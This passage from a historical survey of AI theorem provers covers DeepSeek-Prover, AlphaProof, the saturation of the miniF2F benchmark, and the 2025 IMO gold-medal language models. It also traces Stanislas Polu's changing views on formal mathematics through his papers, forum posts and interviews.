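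Polu and colleagues had named shallow intermediate claims as a main weakness of their own models, and this method addresses that weakness. Ren and colleagues, however, credit other work for the method, chiefly *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, which turns informal proof sketches into formal proofs.

The miniF2F test scores were:

| Version | Fewer attempts | Most attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover (May 2024) | 46.3% in 64 | 50.0% in 65,536 |
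| V1.5 (August 2024), whole proofs only | 50.7% in 64 | 60.2% in 102,400 |
| V1.5 with tree search | 55.0% in 3,200 | 63.5% in 204,800 |
| V2 (April 2025) | 82.4% in 32 | 88.9% in 8,192 |

The last jump is partly due to size, because the V2 model in the table has 671 billion parameters and the earlier ones have 7 billion. But a V2 model with 7 billion parameters, which had learned from the large model's proofs, reached 75.6% in 32 attempts. Without written reasoning, the large model's score fell from 82.4% to 73.8%. Ren and colleagues used a corrected copy of miniF2F, so the comparison with earlier models is not exact.

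All three DeepSeek papers credit expert iteration to Polu and Sutskever's 2020 paper, although Anthony and colleagues had named the method in 2017. This suggests that the idea reached DeepSeek's provers through GPT-f. DeepSeek also tested its provers on miniF2F and added the benchmark's validation problems to the training data of V1.5 and V2. For translation, Xin, Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments with language models rather than Polu's proposal.

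### AlphaProof

AlphaProof returned to choosing one tactic at a time. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first translated about 1 million problems, each several times, into 80 million Lean statements. Their translator was based on Google's Gemini model, and in a test on 50 IMO problems, experts judged 60% of its translations correct. Because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, even an incorrect translation can supply training data.

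The prover is a 3-billion-parameter network first trained on code, mathematical text and human proofs in mathlib. It reads Lean's current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. If a tactic splits a goal into two that need three and seven more steps, the estimate is seven, the length of the longer branch. The search then concentrates on the harder goal, whereas GPT-f gave both the same priority.

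During training, a scheduler favours problems that the prover solves only some of the time, and gives more search time to problems the prover has failed to solve. Each verified proof or disproof becomes training data. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI processor), and translation took another 100,000.

AlphaProof keeps learning during the test on problems that remain unsolved. Gemini generates simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and a program makes systematic changes to the statement, together producing several hundred thousand variants of a single problem. A copy of the prover trains on these variants and the original until it solves the original or runs out of time. On 258 past IMO problems, ordinary search with 12 TPU-hours per problem solved 43.7%. Training on variants, with 500 TPU-days per problem, raised this to 58.3%.

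Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six IMO problems. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

The conditions differed from those of the contest:

- Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One of the two problems that AlphaProof failed to solve took them more than a day to formalize.
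- AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants for each problem it solved, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.
- AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, because mathlib lacked much of the geometry needed even to state such problems.

The test was harder than miniF2F in that its formal statements did not contain the answers. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem that needed one, and AlphaProof disproved many of the wrong ones before attempting a full proof. Two independent judges, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave every solution full marks.

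### AlphaZero or GPT-f?

The table compares the main features of these systems with those of OpenAI's provers.

| | OpenAI, 2020–22 | Lean Copilot | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes | One tactic | One tactic | A whole proof | One tactic |
| Search | Best-first | Best-first | Repeated attempts | AlphaZero-style |
| Learned value function | Yes | No | No | Yes |
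| Learns from its own proofs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trains on translated problems | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Looks up lemmas | No | Yes | No | No |

Hubert and colleagues name AlphaZero as their inspiration for AlphaProof, which takes its search rule from that system. They cite GPT-f and LeanDojo for treating a proof as a series of decisions. They also test on miniF2F, and their training data includes the 327 exercises that Polu and colleagues formalized for expert iteration. The data also includes 80 million translated statements, so the exercises can hardly have affected the result.

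AlphaProof works like OpenAI's provers, and unlike AlphaZero, in two ways. It keeps a single search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of budget, whereas AlphaZero commits to a move and then searches again from the new position. It also discards failed attempts and learns tactics from completed proofs, as in Polu's loop, while AlphaZero learns from lost games too.

These similarities may not come from borrowing. A prover has no opponent and can always return to an earlier goal, so it need not commit to a step. AlphaProof's estimate of proof length also resembles Polu's 11 buckets, but Hubert and colleagues trace its form to MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that came out before Polu's version. They credit the handling of split goals to Meta's HyperTree Proof Search. AlphaProof owes more to AlphaZero than to GPT-f. GPT-f's clearest contribution was to show that a language model could read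 goals and write tactics as plain text, which an AlphaZero-style search could then explore. Polu and colleagues had taken expert iteration from AlphaZero, so part of what the two provers share comes from AlphaZero.

### The end of miniF2F as a useful test

On a corrected version of miniF2F, AlphaProof solved 96.3% of the 244 test problems with two TPU-minutes per problem, and 99.6%, or all but one, in its best setting. Between the same two settings, its score on past IMO problems rose from 33.2% to 58.3%, so large differences in ability now barely show in miniF2F scores.

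PutnamBench, a collection of university-level competition problems, stayed difficult for provers only a little longer. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of its 658 problems in April 2025. By September 2026, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several provers had reportedly solved all 672 problems in the enlarged set. One of them used DeepSeek V4.

### Proofs in ordinary language, checked in Lean

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 at that year's IMO, enough for a gold medal. It solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Hubert and colleagues, in a paper published that November, still described the IMO as out of reach for such models.

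OpenAI's result did not build on formal proof search, and its proofs lacked Lean's guarantee of correctness. OpenAI relied on three former IMO medallists to grade them. Finding graders is manageable for six contest problems, but much harder for long research proofs that few people are qualified to check.

A proof assistant can check formal proofs step by step, including those an AI system writes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in September 2026, along with excerpts from the reasoning of its model Claude. Mathematicians had accepted a proof since the 1990s, so the advance was a version a computer could check.

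## What Polu has said about progress toward olympiad mathematics

Polu has discussed olympiad mathematics in his papers, on the Lean forum and in two interviews from 2024. He made the earliest of these remarks when provers could solve only the easiest contest problems, and the latest after the first medal-level result.

### Early arguments, 2020 to 2022

In the GPT-f paper, Polu and Sutskever gave three reasons to work on theorem proving. First, it probably requires general reasoning, so a better prover might mean progress in reasoning as a whole. Second, a proof assistant checks proofs quickly, which suits search. Third, a program can generate its own training data, because the proof assistant can check any proof. AlphaProof supports the last two reasons, since it depended on fast checking and on proofs it had found itself. The first reason is more doubtful, because AlphaProof writes only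 Lean tactics, and the language model OpenAI used to reach gold-medal level in 2025 did not build on formal proof search.

A few days after releasing the paper, Polu wrote on the Lean forum about a further experiment. The published version of GPT-f rejected any step that relied on a theorem missing from the library. In the experiment, the program could treat the missing theorem as a conjecture and, if the value function rated it highly enough, add it to the queue of goals to prove. A prover that worked this way could invent its own lemmas.

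The same month, Polu took part in *Current status?* (Lacker, 2020), a forum thread about the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI system that wins a gold medal with formal proofs. Kevin Lacker had wondered which IMO problem would be the easiest to formalize. Polu suggested one from 1972 and submitted it to mathlib's archive 28 minutes later. It concerns two real functions that satisfy

f(x + y) + f(x − y) = 2f(x)g(y)

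for all x and y. If f is not zero everywhere and |f(x)| never exceeds 1, contestants must show that |g(y)| never exceeds 1 either. The proof is short. Let M be the least upper bound of |f|. The left side is at most 2M in size, so |f(x)| × |g(y)| ≤ M. If |g(y)| were greater than 1 for some y, then M/|g(y)| would be a smaller upper bound for |f| than M, which is impossible. The problem suits a proof assistant because it asks for a proof rather than an answer and uses only basic facts about real numbers.

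In May 2021, another forum user asked Polu why he had chosen a Transformer over an approach like DreamCoder's. DreamCoder learns to write programs by solving tasks, extracting reusable code from the solutions and practising on tasks it makes up. Polu replied that the two systems' objectives were "not too dissimilar". He compared solving tasks to proof search, extracting code to stating new theorems, and practising to trying to prove those theorems.

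The comparison is loose, because DreamCoder takes its reusable code from solutions that already work, whereas a conjecture may be false. It also fits Polu's ambition better than what his group built next. In the 2022 learning loop, the model tried to prove statements from people and from an inequality generator, not its own conjectures. AlphaProof came closer to the idea by training on lemmas and variants that Gemini proposed.

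By February 2022, the group's prover had solved two problems adapted from the IMO, but Polu and colleagues described their models as "still very far from being competitive with the brightest students". This was accurate, since most of the problems the models could solve were much easier than those at the IMO. Polu later recalled that the group had been working on "very easy problems" from the lower end of the MATH collection.

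### Computing power and the decision to leave

In the Latent Space interview, published in November 2024, Polu described how OpenAI divided its computing power. A large share went to training the GPT models. Researchers on other projects could work on what they liked, but the company steered them by deciding how much computing time each project received. A researcher asked for an amount and had to show progress a few weeks later. A strong negative result counted as progress, and Polu thought it was often more interesting than a positive one. A project's allocation might grow and then fall almost to zero when the work changed direction. Polu generally got the computing time he needed because mathematics fitted OpenAI's aims.

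One of the interviewers cited a blog post in which Polu put his total at more than 10,000 fine-tuned models and 10 million A100-hours. That is about 200 times the computing time of the full 2022 learning loop, so it is hard to tell from the published runs how much experimentation preceded them.

Polu left OpenAI in September 2022. He told Latent Space that he had enjoyed research but found it hard. Weeks of digging would produce a finding that excited him for 12 seconds and then seemed obvious. He had also used GPT-4 inside OpenAI before its release and thought such models could already create enormous value. OpenAI's revenue was still tiny, which suggested to him that what was missing was products. He also thought that if artificial general intelligence was close, this might be the last chance to start a company.

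Polu gave a further reason for leaving, the only one about mathematics, in Sequoia Capital's interview *Dust's Gabriel Hubert and Stanislas Polu*, apparently recorded in mid-2024. He had come to feel that "it would be hard to invent an artificial mathematician with the current technology". He saw his research as "a very long slow path forward" rather than a dead end. He acknowledged that his motives were contradictory, since he was leaving both because AI might soon do everything and because it would be slow to do mathematics.

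Progress was faster than he expected. Language models reached gold-medal level at the IMO less than three years after he left, and by 2026 they were producing publishable research mathematics. However, he was talking about the technology of 2022. The later models reasoned at length before answering, which GPT-4 did not do, so he may have been right that GPT-4's methods alone would not have been enough. Both interviews took place about two years after he left, so hindsight may have affected his account.

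### Doubts about reasoning, and AlphaProof

In the Sequoia interview, Polu was disappointed with recent progress. Models had gained longer context and could handle images and sound, but he thought their reasoning had been "pretty flat" since GPT-4 finished training about two years earlier. He had predicted a major breakthrough in reasoning for 2024 and said it had not come. He did not conclude that the technology had reached its limit. He pointed out that the next models needed far more GPUs working in sync, and that in a cluster of that size some GPUs fail almost all the time.

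Polu was still "extremely bullish" about combining language models with formal mathematics. He argued that automatic checking would probably "unlock something at some point", although it had not yet. Gabriel Hubert, his co-founder at Dust, recalled that Polu used to explain the wider purpose by saying "maths is the door to software, software is the door to the rest".

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's silver-medal result that July, and it is unclear whether Polu spoke before or after the announcement. In September, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Polu's original prediction for 2024 therefore looks more accurate than his mid-year doubts about it. According to the interview's written summary, Polu and Hubert called o1 an incremental advance, but neither mentions o1 in the transcript, so the summary is weak evidence of what Polu thought.

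In the Latent Space interview, Polu called AlphaProof's result "mind blowing". He and Guillaume Lample, who worked on similar provers at Meta, had been aiming at the IMO. They had solved a few problems, but a medal had seemed remote. But he saw "nothing too magical" in AlphaProof's method, which Google DeepMind had not yet published. Drawing on a recent talk by David Silver of DeepMind, he attributed the result to reinforcement learning and the much larger supply of data from autoformalization.

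The AlphaProof paper, published a year later, largely supports him, although he did not mention the training on variants of each test problem.

Polu also thought that AlphaProof and GPT-4 had vindicated the reasoning team's early belief in scale. He said that when he joined OpenAI, the excitement was about applying more computing power to reasoning. The figures partly support that belief. AlphaProof used about 90 times as many processor-days as OpenAI's 2022 loop, although the chips differ. But more than half of those processor-days went to translation, so the extra computing power helped partly by supplying the new problems that Polu's group had lacked.

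When the interviewers asked how AI mathematics had developed since his early work, Polu discussed only DeepMind's result. He mentioned o1 later, while discussing how well models call outside software. He did not say whether a language model might reach olympiad level without a proof assistant.

### Interviews about Dust

Polu's other interviews are about AI agents for business. In June 2026, almost a year after the first gold-medal results, he told MLOps Community that models can be superhuman at one task and hopeless at a slightly different one, but he was talking about workplace agents and did not mention mathematics, the IMO or AlphaProof. Madrona's earlier interview, *Dust Founders Bet Foundation Models Will Change How Companies Work*, does not cover mathematics either.

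In another interview, apparently from 2026, Polu admitted that he had been wrong about when AI progress would level off, according to Summify's machine-written summary, *The Model-Agnostic AI Platform Betting That No Single Lab Will Win*. The summary does not quote him on this or report any comment on mathematics. None of these interviews includes his view of the 2025 gold medals.

### Two forecasts from January 2023

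Others in the field did take a position on whether the first AI system to succeed at the IMO would write formal proofs. The Grand Challenge assumed that an AI system would need formal proofs to do well and to earn people's trust. When Lacker's thread revived in January 2023, Jason Rute, Polu's co-author on PACT, wrote there that he had become less certain. He had been 99% sure that the first solution would be formal until he saw Minerva, a Google language model that solves mathematics problems in ordinary language, and was now 80% sure. He did not know whether producing plausible nonsense was a basic property of language models or a fixable fault.

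Two days later Daniel Selsam, who had created the Grand Challenge, wrote "I think formal is now the underdog". When others asked what breakthrough they had missed, he replied that his point was that there had been none. He argued that models that could not write coherent sentences a few years earlier had improved by getting bigger. Larger models reliably predicted text better, better prediction reliably brought new abilities, and there was still plenty of room to add computing power and data. A formal system would need a lot of hard human work that few people had a strong incentive to do. Selsam agreed that current models were nowhere near solving IMO problems, but he expected them to get there eventually as a side effect of general progress.

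Mario Carneiro, an expert on Metamath and Lean, objected that this extrapolation ignored cost. He said only large companies could run the biggest models, and they might eventually decide that a mathematics problem wasn't worth the expense. In July 2023, Joseph Myers reported that ChatGPT had answered that year's first IMO problem with nonsense and had not even guessed the right answer.

Who was right depends on whether success means any medal or gold. AlphaProof was the first to reach a medal standard, using formal proofs, in 2024. But the Grand Challenge was about gold, and systems using ordinary language reached that first. In July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google and OpenAI both announced language models that had solved the same five of the six problems. The outcome Rute thought more likely did not happen, although he had given the alternative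 a 20% chance and had revised his estimate in the right direction.

Selsam was right about gold and partly right about why. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes OpenAI's result to general-purpose techniques that extend far beyond contest mathematics, which fits his idea of a side effect. But his argument relied mainly on bigger models and more data, while these techniques let a model reason longer on each problem and handle tasks whose answers are hard to check. He also underestimated formal methods. Google DeepMind did have the incentive to pursue them, and its translation model did much of the work he had expected people to do.

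OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, shows the size of the advance more clearly than the medal does. It compared benchmarks by how long their problems take the best human solvers, about one minute for a MATH problem and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem. Epoch AI cautioned that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. If so, language models had reached this level before the contest, which strengthens Selsam's case.

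Polu had used GPT-4 months before Selsam and Rute wrote, and his conclusion differed from Selsam's: he thought the model was ready for everyday work but saw no quick route from it to an artificial mathematician. In 2024 he still had high hopes for formal mathematics, mainly because it removes the need for human graders, which OpenAI's later gold-medal proofs required.
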